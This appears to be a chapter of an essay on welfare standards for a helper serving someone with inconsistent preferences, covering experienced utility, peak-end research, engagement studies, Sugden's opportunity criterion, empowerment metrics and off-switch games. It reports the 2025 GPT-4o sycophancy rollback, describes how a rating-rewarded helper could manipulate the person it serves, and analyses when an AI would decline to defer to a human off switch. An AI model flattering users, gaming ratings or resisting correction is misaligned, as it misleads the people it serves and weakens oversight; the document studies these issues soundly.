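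Joe understands what cake and fruit are, so both of his choices count and neither food ranks above the other. Bernheim and Sugden agree that Joe has made no error, but they disagree about what a helper should aim for. Bernheim still wants to judge whether people are better off, using their choices as the guide, whereas Sugden would judge by the opportunities they have. While all three dishes are available, the diner gets curry either way, because a helper who follows Bernheim brings it and one who follows Sugden offers a menu from which the diner orders it.

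When the pizza runs out, both remaining dishes are unbeaten, so Bernheim's method gives the helper no reason to prefer either. If the diner is at the table, the helper can let them choose, and they will take the salad. If the diner has asked for a meal to be ready when they get home, the helper has to choose between the two dishes using something other than the record of choices.

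## Going by what the person enjoys

When a diner's past choices don't settle whether to bring curry or salad, a helper can compare how much the diner enjoyed each dish. If the diner has eaten both many times and enjoyed the salad more, the helper brings salad. This strategy gives each dish a score, so it produces a ranking, possibly with ties, however incoherent the diner's choices are.

Going by enjoyment works best when a diner's choices between salad and curry conflict for reasons that have little to do with the food, such as whether the menu calls the salad "fresh" or "light". If the diner rates the salad 7 out of 10 and the curry 6 under both descriptions, the helper has a reason to bring salad. If the ratings also change with the wording, the helper still doesn't know which dish to bring.

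### Experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. The paper gives the example of a patient with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility despite their very different experienced utilities.

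People can report on an experience at different times, so there are several further terms:

- *Instant utility* is how a moment feels while it is happening.
- *Remembered utility* is the person's later judgement of the whole episode.
- *Predicted utility* is how the person expects an outcome to feel.
- *Total utility* is the value of the whole episode, which anyone can calculate from a record of its moments.

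Kahneman and colleagues derive the formula for total utility from three conditions. Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad must change nothing. Improving any moment must never make the whole worse. And replacing one part of an episode with a better part must make the whole better. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that converts ratings into amounts one can add up, with zero for a neutral moment. The order of the moments therefore makes no difference, and a pleasure that lasts twice as long counts twice as much.

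A helper can observe enjoyment in four main ways, each with its own weakness.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the moment | Ask for a score during the meal | They miss what happens before and after |
| Later ratings | Ask the next day how the meal was | People remember the most intense moment and the end, and largely ignore how long things lasted |
| Behaviour | Note whether the diner clears the plate or orders the dish again | People keep using things that don't make them happier |
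| Physiology | Record facial expressions or brain activity | The signals also depend on expectations and context |

These problems don't rule out measuring enjoyment. Kahneman and colleagues point out that the pleasure people report from sugar solutions, and the pain they report from electric shocks, change with the dose in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. But a helper needs the diner's rating of 7 on Monday to mean the same level of enjoyment as a 7 on Friday.

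### The diner's ratings

Suppose the diner scores each dish during the meal, and then scores how they feel the next morning.

| | Pizza | Curry | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the meal | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Next morning | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Pizza scores highest in the first row and salad in the second, and equal weights produce a three-way tie. If the meal has weight w and the morning has weight 1 − w, pizza scores 5 + 3w, curry 6 + w and salad 8 − 3w. Pizza wins when w is above one-half, and salad wins when it is below. Curry, which the diner orders from the full menu, never wins outright.

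The helper therefore needs a reason beyond the ratings for its choice of weights. One option is to weight by duration, as the formula for total utility does. If dinner takes 40 minutes and the diner feels its effects for two hours the next morning, w is one-quarter and salad scores higher, at 7.25. If the effects last only 20 minutes, w is two-thirds and pizza scores higher, at 7. Weighting by duration treats a minute of dinner and a minute of the morning as equally important, which Kahneman and colleagues defend on the ground that an outcome's total value shouldn't depend on when someone assesses it. A diner with an important meeting at nine might reasonably want the morning to count for more.

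The tie also depends on every step on the scale being worth the same. With equal weights, curry wins if going from 7 to 8 adds less pleasure than going from 5 to 6, because its two ratings are moderate. If going from 7 to 8 adds more, pizza and salad tie ahead of curry. The function v in the formula is meant to correct for this, but the helper would have to find out what v is for this diner.

Using old ratings to choose the next meal is also difficult. *Back to Kahneman* argues that suitable episodes for this method may be hard to find, because the measurement has to capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and each episode has to be independent of any others it might be combined with. Meals often fail the second condition, since a diner who has had pizza three nights running may no longer rate it 8. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the lower rating already includes the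 effect of the earlier pizzas. That works for someone adding up last week's enjoyment, but a helper deciding what to bring tonight has to predict the effect.

So far the morning score has meant how the diner feels in the morning. If it is the diner's rating of last night's dinner instead, it is a remembered utility, and averaging the two rows would count the same meal twice. The helper then has to decide which report of the meal to trust.

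### Choosing from memory

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether memory leads people to choose a worse experience. In one trial, each of 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the researchers raised the temperature to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half did the longer trial first. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

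The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, yet 22 of the 32 participants chose to repeat it. In a replication in which people didn't rate their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 also chose the long trial.

The results fit the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an episode by averaging how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. For the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, the average discomfort rating was 8.5 out of 14 after one minute and 4.4 at the end. If 8.5 was also the peak, the short trial scores 8.5 under the rule and the long one about 6.5, so the long trial seems milder. Seventeen of the 21 chose the long trial. The other 11 students, who felt little or no improvement, split almost evenly between the two trials.

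Kahneman and colleagues call the preference a mistake. Nobody mentioned an advantage of the long trial, and the researchers doubt anyone would have kept a hand in the water after the first minute if offered a dry towel. Part of the mistake was factual, since six students thought the long trial was shorter and nine reported no difference. But most people who knew which trial was longer didn't seem to use that knowledge. When people in related experiments chose between descriptions of a long and a short trial, they almost always avoided the extra pain. A helper can therefore prevent some of these mistakes by putting the facts side by side before the person chooses.

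The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Kahneman and colleagues describe patients in a Toronto hospital who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that took 23 minutes on average. The patients' later ratings of total pain correlated at 0.67 with the average of their peak pain and their pain at the end, but at only 0.03 with the duration. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

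Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a doctor should prolong pain in this way. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replies that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma. One reason to prolong it is that a patient who remembers the procedure as less unpleasant may be more willing to have another when they need it. The colonoscopy trial was designed to test this. The benefit to the patient's later health would then justify the extra minute, and the doctor could explain this and ask the patient's permission.

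These findings are a reason not to rely on the diner's verdict the next day, which a restaurant could improve by ending a mediocre dinner with an excellent chocolate. The findings are also a reason not to treat repeat orders as proof of enjoyment, because people choose what to repeat from memory. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how good it was on average, which reduces the bias.

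Memories still have some value of their own. One outcome Kahneman and colleagues describe is a safari together with the later evenings spent showing slides and telling stories about it. If the diner enjoys talking about a curry for weeks, that pleasure belongs in the total too.

### Whether people choose what they expect to enjoy

People may also knowingly choose something they expect to enjoy less. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job that paid $140,000 but left time for only six. Most participants said which job they would choose and also which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied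 with life.

The two answers matched 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were unrelated. Most of the mismatches were in the same direction, as these results from the students show. The results exclude people who expected no difference in happiness.

| Option A or option B | Chose A but expected to be happier with B | Chose B but expected to be happier with A |
|---|---|---|
| A practical career or one that follows an interest | 35% | 3% |
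| More income or more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | 2% | 3% |

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Among people who expected the same happiness from an option, those who expected it to give them a stronger sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status were more likely to choose it. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting happiness.

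Happiness was still by far the best single predictor of the students' choices. On its own it explained 38% of the variation, and adding the other eleven factors raised this only to 41%. But the number of mismatches varied widely between decisions. The scenarios modelled on important decisions in students' lives produced the most and the fruit produced the fewest, so enjoyment is a better guide to small choices, such as what to have for dinner, than to important ones, such as a career.

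The survey's choices were hypothetical, and people predicted their happiness without living through either option. Asking the same people both questions may also have made them look for a contrast. When different people answered each question, the average gap between choice and expected happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

### When people use things they don't enjoy

A company that runs an app can see what people do far more easily than how they feel, so it may wrongly assume that people who open the app every day enjoy it. In the best test of this assumption, researchers paid people to stop using an app.

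In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered about a quarter of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

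The Facebook users assigned to the longer break scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a combined index, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The figure for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions.

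Two of the lead researchers had already run a Facebook experiment, published in 2020. It was the largest such experiment until this one, which had about twenty times as many participants. The newer study also tracked what people did on their phones. They spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps. So the results mainly compare these platforms with other apps, and are weaker evidence about time away from screens. They suggest that heavy use is a poor sign that people are better off, but the effects are too small to support the conclusion that use does great harm.

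A platform can also use engagement to decide what to show people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied how Twitter did this. Its algorithm predicted which posts a user would reply to, share or linger over. The researchers asked 806 users about the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. For each post, users said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

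Users valued the algorithm's posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued its political posts less, by 0.18. The algorithm's posts made them happier by 0.12 standard deviations and angrier by 0.27, so even a helper that measured feelings directly would have to decide how much anger to accept for a given amount of happiness.

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the posts each user said they wanted. It made people happier and less angry. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from people with opposing politics. Someone who values hearing the other side may not want the feed that makes them feel best, and may not notice that it shows them less of the other side.

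### When an assistant learns to please

Chatbots let a company collect ratings in the moment from millions of people. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after using such ratings to train it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened. The company trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

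OpenAI had other scores that discouraged *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of those scores, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

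The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The diner's ratings have the same problem. A helper that asks for them only during the meal will keep bringing pizza and never learn how the diner feels the next morning.

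The gap may also develop over much longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of the chatbots for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. A user could enjoy every conversation and rate each one highly, and the ratings would not show that the user had stopped calling a friend.

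This study doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the decline. People who were already becoming isolated may have turned to them, and 63% of the original users didn't return for the second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction for this dropout, and the results were similar when they included only people still using chatbots.

Some users both benefit and become dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research that identified "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use of companion chatbots. It also describes users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended the relationship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also notes that chatbots may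 have therapeutic uses, and that studies of their effects on mental health are still small and rarely long-term. For now, developers have good reason to measure well-being over months, but not to assume that enjoyable conversations are harmful.

### What enjoyment leaves out

A diner may turn down a lamb curry they would enjoy because they object to eating animals. Bringing it anyway would be a poor way to help, even if they would rate it highly. Similarly, the people who chose a practical career or a selective college in the 2012 survey may have known what they were giving up. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that such choices aren't mistakes, and mentions that Kahneman later "gave up on happiness".

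Kahneman and colleagues apply their 1997 theory only where "a separate value judgment" has already established that experience is a relevant way to assess the outcome, and they don't claim that experience covers everything people care about. An ordinary dinner often meets this condition, but not when the diner chooses salad because of animal welfare or the cost of the curry.

A helper could try to include other aims, such as purpose and control, by asking the diner to rate them alongside enjoyment. It would then need to know how much each one counts. Benjamin and colleagues' survey estimates such weights for students as a group from their choices. A helper that estimated one person's weights this way would be relying on the same conflicting choices that led it to look at enjoyment.

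### Why brain signals don't settle it

It might seem that a brain scan could avoid these arguments by measuring pleasure directly. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains why it can't. One of the best-studied signals comes from cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning. In simple experiments their activity resembles a *prediction error*, the difference between what someone gets and what they expected:

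δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward just received, V is how good the person expects a situation to be, and γ is how much they care about later rewards. If nothing follows the meal, the middle term is zero, so a diner who expects a pizza worth 8 and gets one has an error of 0. If the same diner expects a salad worth 3 and gets one worth 5, the error is 2. A helper that treated the error as a measure of enjoyment would bring the salad, even though the diner enjoyed the pizza more.

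Zhu argues that brain data can inform judgements about welfare only under four conditions. The measurement must reliably track what it is meant to measure, and the data must distinguish between rival models of how the person decides. Whoever uses the data must state and defend their standard of welfare, and must show that the proposed use is legitimate and workable. Brain data can then help distinguish two explanations that fit the same choices, or identify the moments when a cue such as the smell of food drives the choice. But no measurement can determine which of the diner's choices or feelings should count. Zhu makes the same point about AI systems trained on human feedback, whose internal reward signals do not measure anyone's welfare.

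### Changing the person instead of the outcome

A helper that gets credit for high ratings can raise them by changing the diner rather than improving the meal. Hungry people enjoy food more, so bringing the pizza an hour late might raise its score from 8 to 9. The helper could also lower the diner's expectations, or serve so much salty food that other dishes start to taste bland. Its choice of meals can create tastes that it then satisfies, just as leading questions can create the answers it wants.

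Milli and colleagues point to a similar process on social media. They compared posts selected by the algorithm with posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow, but people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. So over time the algorithm also influences the feed that is meant to show what users would see without it.

Measuring total utility closes some of these loopholes. If the diner also rates the hour of waiting, the late pizza may no longer get the higher total. Total utility doesn't correct for lasting changes in taste, because a diner who has come to love pizza does enjoy it more. As a precaution, developers can judge the helper by ratings it could not have influenced, such as those the diner gave before it started work, or compare its diners with similar people who have a different helper or none. They can also use ratings to find out what went wrong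 without rewarding the system for higher ratings.

Changing someone's tastes isn't always wrong. People learn to like coffee, chilli and opera, and are often glad that they did. The diner might want help learning to enjoy salad. The helper should get the diner's agreement first, because afterwards the diner is likely to approve of the change whether they have come to love salad or pizza.

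## Leaving the choice to the person

When the kitchen has run out of pizza and the diner is at the table, the waiter can tell them what is left, answer questions about it and bring whatever they order, which will be salad. The waiter doesn't need to work out whether curry or salad is better for them. This differs from predicting the diner's choice, because a helper that predicts still decides what arrives, while here the diner decides. The waiter has done well if they listed every available dish, described the dishes truthfully and brought whatever the diner ordered.

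### The opportunity criterion

The economist Robert Sugden has developed a detailed defence of this approach. Economists' traditional argument for markets, that they give people what they prefer, assumes that people have coherent preferences. Sugden (2004) proposed a standard in *The opportunity criterion* that doesn't need this assumption and judges an arrangement by the options people have, whatever they then choose. He later described the standard in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* as each person's opportunity, whenever they face a choice, "to satisfy whatever preferences he then wants to act on".

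The argument depends on how people think of their future selves. Economists often model someone with inconsistent preferences as several selves in conflict, which leaves a helper unsure which self to serve. Sugden describes a *responsible* person, who regards whatever they later want as their own preference, even if they can't predict it and wouldn't choose it now. A responsible diner who orders salad tonight and curry when pizza is back on the menu regards both choices as their own, so they have a reason to want both dishes available.

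Sugden's 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, builds on the principle that everyone can accept that more opportunity is better for them than less. On this view, adding pizza to a menu of curry and salad is good for the diner, even though it changes their order from salad to curry and they never eat the pizza. The cycle in the diner's preferences therefore gives a helper no reason to remove any dish.

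Sugden compares the consumer to a sovereign, whose subjects carry out her orders rather than weigh her preferences. The comparison works for a waiter's customers but less well for a doctor's patients, who usually want to know which treatment is better for them as well as which treatments they can have.

### Why competition can satisfy the criterion

Sugden's 2004 model contains consumers whose choices may follow no consistent pattern, and *arbitrageurs*, traders who compete to profit from dealing with them. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

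1. Suppose one person would sell a curry voucher for £8 and another would pay £12 for it. An arbitrageur can buy it from the first and sell it to the second.
2. A rival can take over the business by paying the seller £9 or charging the buyer £11.
3. The competition continues until everyone can buy and sell at the same price.
4. At that point, any deal people could make among themselves is either already open to them or worse for someone than a deal that is.

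*Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) proves the last step. Suppose curry vouchers cost £12 and pizza vouchers £10. Ann has a curry voucher, and Ben wants to trade her his pizza voucher and £1 for it. Ann has no reason to agree, because at market prices she can turn her curry voucher into a pizza voucher and £2. The same holds for groups of any size. When people trade among themselves, their gains and losses at market prices add up to zero, so if a deal gives one person more than the market would, it gives someone else less.

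The proof assumes that people always welcome more money, but it doesn't refer to their preferences. Their choices can otherwise depend on what else is on offer, as the diner's do. Prices must also balance supply and demand, so people's choices have to be predictable overall, though they needn't be coherent. Sugden concludes that competition makes even money pumps benign in their overall effects.

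The criterion ignores how money is distributed, so a market can satisfy it while some people can't afford dinner. The result also depends on competition. Someone with only one waiter, or only one AI assistant on their phone, can't turn to a rival who would offer the missing option. The theorem therefore supports letting people switch helpers easily, but it gives little reason to trust any one helper.

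### People who want fewer options

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015; Sugden's reply has the same title), Christian Schubert objected that the responsible person is a poor role model. Real people often want to limit their own future choices, for example to resist a powerful passing emotion or to avoid having too many options. Sugden's formal theory gives no value to being able to restrict one's later opportunities. Schubert would ask instead whether an arrangement lets people try out and learn new preferences.

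Sugden replied that accepting one's future preferences only means leaving future decisions to one's future self. That self may act on impulse, but may also think carefully or have spent years cultivating better tastes. He also doubted that learning could replace ordinary opportunity as the standard, since most people would rather do their weekly shop at a supermarket with everything they normally buy than at a niche shop that sells only things they have never tried.

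Sugden accepts that some people want others to enforce limits on them, for instance to help them resist addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for such cases. He considers these cases exceptional, and points out that critics give them far more attention than the common case of people who choose inconsistently but don't want to be constrained. The diner, as described so far, belongs to the common case.

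The exception may matter more for a personal helper than for Sugden, whose criterion is meant to guide public policy. Suppose the diner says in the afternoon, "Don't let me order curry tonight," and then orders curry at eight. A helper that always obeys the latest order can't help the diner avoid curry, but one that refuses overrules a diner who may have good reasons for changing their mind. The two can agree on a rule beforehand, such as letting the diner cancel the request only before six o'clock. The helper then enforces the diner's own decision about how much to bind themselves.

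*Taking psychology seriously* raises a different objection, based on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. It calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. Sugden values people's sense of being in control of what they do, and the paper argues that this requires "agentic capabilities" as well as options. A diner who can't read the menu, or is too anxious to speak to the waiter, has three dishes available but little control over which one arrives. A good helper would read the menu aloud or give the diner more time. But the helper then has to judge how capable the diner is, which gives the helper back some of the authority that the criterion was meant to remove.

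### Comparing menus when neither contains the other

The principle that more options are better can rank two menus only if one contains everything on the other. A restaurant can't use it to decide whether to replace the curry with pizza, because each menu has a dish that the other lacks. Most real changes also remove some options and add others.

Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, proposes allowing a change if people can keep what they chose before it and the new arrangement also meets a strong form of Sugden's criterion. The reasoning is that people are responsible for having passed over their other options, so they can't complain about losing them. Crettez applies this to a country that opens up to trade, where price changes could leave some people unable to afford what they used to buy. The government can compensate them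 by taxing people whose usual purchases have become cheaper, with taxes and compensation balancing within each country.

The diner shows a weakness in the requirement that people can keep their earlier choice. Suppose the restaurant serves two dishes at a time and always keeps the one the diner last picked:

| Menu | The diner picks | The restaurant's next change |
|---|---|---|
| curry, salad | salad | replaces curry with pizza |
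| salad, pizza | pizza | replaces salad with curry |
| pizza, curry | curry | replaces pizza with salad |
| curry, salad | salad | replaces curry with pizza |

Every change lets the diner keep their previous choice, yet after three changes the menu is back where it started. So the requirement can protect the diner from losing something they chose, but it can't show that one menu is better than another. A simpler rule for a helper is to add options without removing any, as long as space and budget allow, and to ask before replacing one.

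### Whether people want to decide for themselves

People might prefer to hand their decisions to someone more consistent. Herweg and colleagues tested this by offering participants "choice assistants", each of which could apply a rule such as transitivity on their behalf. Across four rules, participants in the main experiment accepted an assistant 61% of the time.

People were less willing to accept an assistant once they saw what it would have done. Of those who ended up rejecting an assistant and still broke its rule, 29% had accepted the assistant at first. Of those who changed their choices to follow the rule, only 3% had changed their minds about the assistant.

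Another 112 participants saw the lotteries in a plainer format. In 42 conflicts, someone had accepted the transitivity assistant and then made choices that broke its rule. The person dismissed the assistant in 31% of these conflicts and changed nothing in most of the rest. No one kept the assistant and revised their choices to follow the rule. A helper should therefore treat permission to decide as provisional, and show the person some of its decisions before relying on that permission. The results don't show that people object to all delegation, because these assistants applied abstract rules and had no other information about the person.

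People seem less protective of other people's choices than of their own. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) asked "choice architects" to decide which of three options another participant could choose. Each option paid one amount that day and another six months later, and taking more money early meant getting less in total. The architects could remove options, or leave them all in place and send advice.

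Many architects removed options anyway. When one option paid nothing that day and 15 later, 15% withheld an option that paid 2 that day and 9 later, and 31% withheld one that paid 4 that day and 2 later. Most believed they were helping, but they couldn't have been sparing anyone temptation or effort, because the other participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available.

The restrictions suggest that people project their own ideals onto others. Ambuehl and colleagues found that more patient architects forced more patience on others. Delaying every payment, which removes the temptation of immediate money, didn't make them more lenient. The architects did take some account of what the other person wanted, and were stricter with people who said they were unhappy about being impatient than with people who were content to be impatient. But they wrongly assumed that others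 would choose much as they would themselves, so their restrictions often failed to achieve even what the architects intended.

A developer who thinks everyone should eat more salad could make the same mistake, affecting millions of diners. Before a helper removes an option for someone's own good, whoever instructs it should check what that person would have chosen and whether advice would be enough.

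### Empowerment

AI researchers have turned a similar idea into a number. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. The standard formula is

empowerment = max I(a; s′),

where a is the person's action, s′ is the state that follows, and I is their *mutual information*, the number of bits that the action reveals about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions, so the formula doesn't depend on what they want.

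Suppose there are three possible states, in which the diner has curry, pizza or salad.

| How the waiter behaves | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Brings whichever of the three dishes the diner orders | log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits |
| Brings what the diner orders, but the pizza has run out | 1 bit |
| Offers all three, but brings each of the other two dishes one time in ten | about 0.66 bits |
| Brings curry whatever the diner says | 0 bits |

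By this measure, two dishes that reliably arrive are worth more than three from a waiter who gets one order in five wrong.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trained assistants to maximise a version called *effective empowerment*, which uses the person's actual behaviour in place of the maximum and adds up the information over time, giving later moments less weight. In one test, the assistant moved blocks out of the way of a simulated human trying to reach a goal. The new method did much better than an earlier empowerment method when there were five or more blocks. In another, the assistant passed ingredients to a simulated cook in a video game. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91, against 39 for an assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward and 69 for one that moved at random. It also scored highest in two other kitchens, by smaller margins.

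The paper proves that maximising effective empowerment can also help people get what they want, but the proof assumes that each person has a reward function and that the possible reward functions are evenly spread over all outcomes. A helper can use the measure for the diner without either assumption, but then the guarantee doesn't apply. The tests did not involve real people. The paper also warns that people sometimes want fewer options. A family that has a child can no longer travel as freely, and an assistant that tried to prevent this would be doing harm.

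*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to improve an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. The method takes existing programs and uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose estimated probability stays above a threshold, and then to stop. It fills in the routine parts and leaves the less predictable decisions to the programmer.

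Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one with a cap on the length of its suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programmers who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

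The empowering assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so the programmers may simply have liked shorter interruptions. In simulations, however, the method led to more correct programs than an untrained assistant limited to even shorter suggestions, which is some evidence against this explanation. All the tests used competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

The diner always orders curry from the full menu. Because the order is perfectly predictable, it carries no information, and under this method effective empowerment is zero whether or not the waiter asks. An assistant that completes whatever is predictable would go back to predicting the choice and bring the curry without asking, so the diner would lose the chance to order something else. A helper that aims to leave choices to people needs a separate rule about which decisions to hand over, however predictable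 they are.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could achieve. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability C that the person would achieve it if they had it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals).

If the diner can get any of three dishes for certain, and we ignore the delay, the measure again gives log₂ 3. Unlike standard empowerment, it allows for human limitations, because C falls if people get confused or make mistakes. Squaring C favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones.

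The measure can therefore account for both the length of a menu and the difficulty of using it. Suppose a menu of thirty dishes is so confusing that the diner gets the dish they are looking for with probability C. The long menu gives them more power than the three-dish menu if 30C² is greater than 3, or C is above about 32%. A diner who got the wrong dish two times in three would still count as better off with the long menu. This seems too generous, and it happens because the measure counts every possible goal equally, including dishes the diner would never want. Heitzig and Potham hope that a helper that ignores people's actual goals can still be useful, but they leave the experiments to a companion paper.

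Counting the outcomes a person can reach cannot show whether their values are still their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of someone whom an assistant unconsciously pressures into putting economic needs above environmental protection, or the reverse. That person can still do everything they could before. The paper argues that an empowering assistant should treat values as something people must discover for themselves.

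Empowering one person can also disempower someone else. A helper that holds back the last salad in case one diner wants it takes that option away from people at the next table. In the simulations in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that had a body and maximised one person's empowerment disempowered a bystander in 56% of environments. One that had a body and inferred the person's goal did so in 61%, so the problem is not limited to assistants that maximise empowerment. Without a body, the two assistants did so in 31% and 58% of environments.

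### When an AI helper has a reason to defer

In an assistance game, the helper lets the person decide only if it expects this to produce a better result. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies the simplest form of this decision, in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a human stop it.

Suppose a helper is considering bringing a diner curry. Bringing it is worth 10 if it suits the diner and −10 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The helper assigns probability p to the curry suiting the diner, and the diner makes the wrong decision with probability e.

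- If the helper acts at once, it expects 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.
- If it defers, it expects 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Deferring is better only when the diner's chance of being wrong, e, is less than the helper's, 1 − p. If the diner errs 10% of the time and p is 70%, deferring is worth 6 and acting is worth 4. If p is 95% and the diner's error rate is the same, deferring is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so the helper acts without asking.

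*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how sure a robot should be about what a human wants. If the robot is very sure, and knows the human to be irrational, it has less reason to let the human switch it off. If it is very unsure, it will keep deferring but may be too inefficient to be useful. Benavoli and colleagues criticise the 2017 model for treating an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst result. They use a more realistic model in which people make random errors, mostly when choosing between options of similar value.

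That model produced the result described earlier, that a helper will remain under the supervision of an imperfectly rational person only if it represents its own uncertainty about what they want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) first proved this. Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which a helper learned from 30 error-prone choices. A helper that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred. Helpers that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes deferred, even when they calculated the possible error only roughly.

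Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for a helper to defer, since it may be uncertain and still trust itself more than the person. If deferring carries any penalty, a helper with no uncertainty will never defer, even to a perfectly rational person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to stay in charge shouldn't penalise a helper for messaging them. A developer who trains an assistant to interrupt as little as possible may be imposing such a penalty.

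Under this approach, the diner loses the decision because their choices fit no utility function, even though they have made no mistakes. If the helper has seen only the pairwise choices, its best-fitting utilities are equal, and the diner seems to choose at random. In the example above, e is then one-half, and deferring is never better than both acting and doing nothing. Under Sugden's criterion, the diner should decide even if the helper would choose better. A developer who agrees with Sugden has to build deference in as a rule, because an assistance game will not always produce it.

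### Where leaving the choice to the person fails

A long list of options may be more than people can use. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, shoppers who could sample 24 jams bought less often than those who could sample six. Schubert cites this as evidence of *choice overload*, but Sugden replies that later research did not replicate it, and asks how Walmart and Amazon could be so successful if large ranges put people off. The failed replications are a good reason not to assume that more choice generally stops people from choosing. The success of large shops is weaker evidence, since people may like a wide range and still choose badly from it, and online shops help by sorting and filtering what they sell. A helper can also show a short list first, as long as the person can see how the helper made it and ask for the rest.

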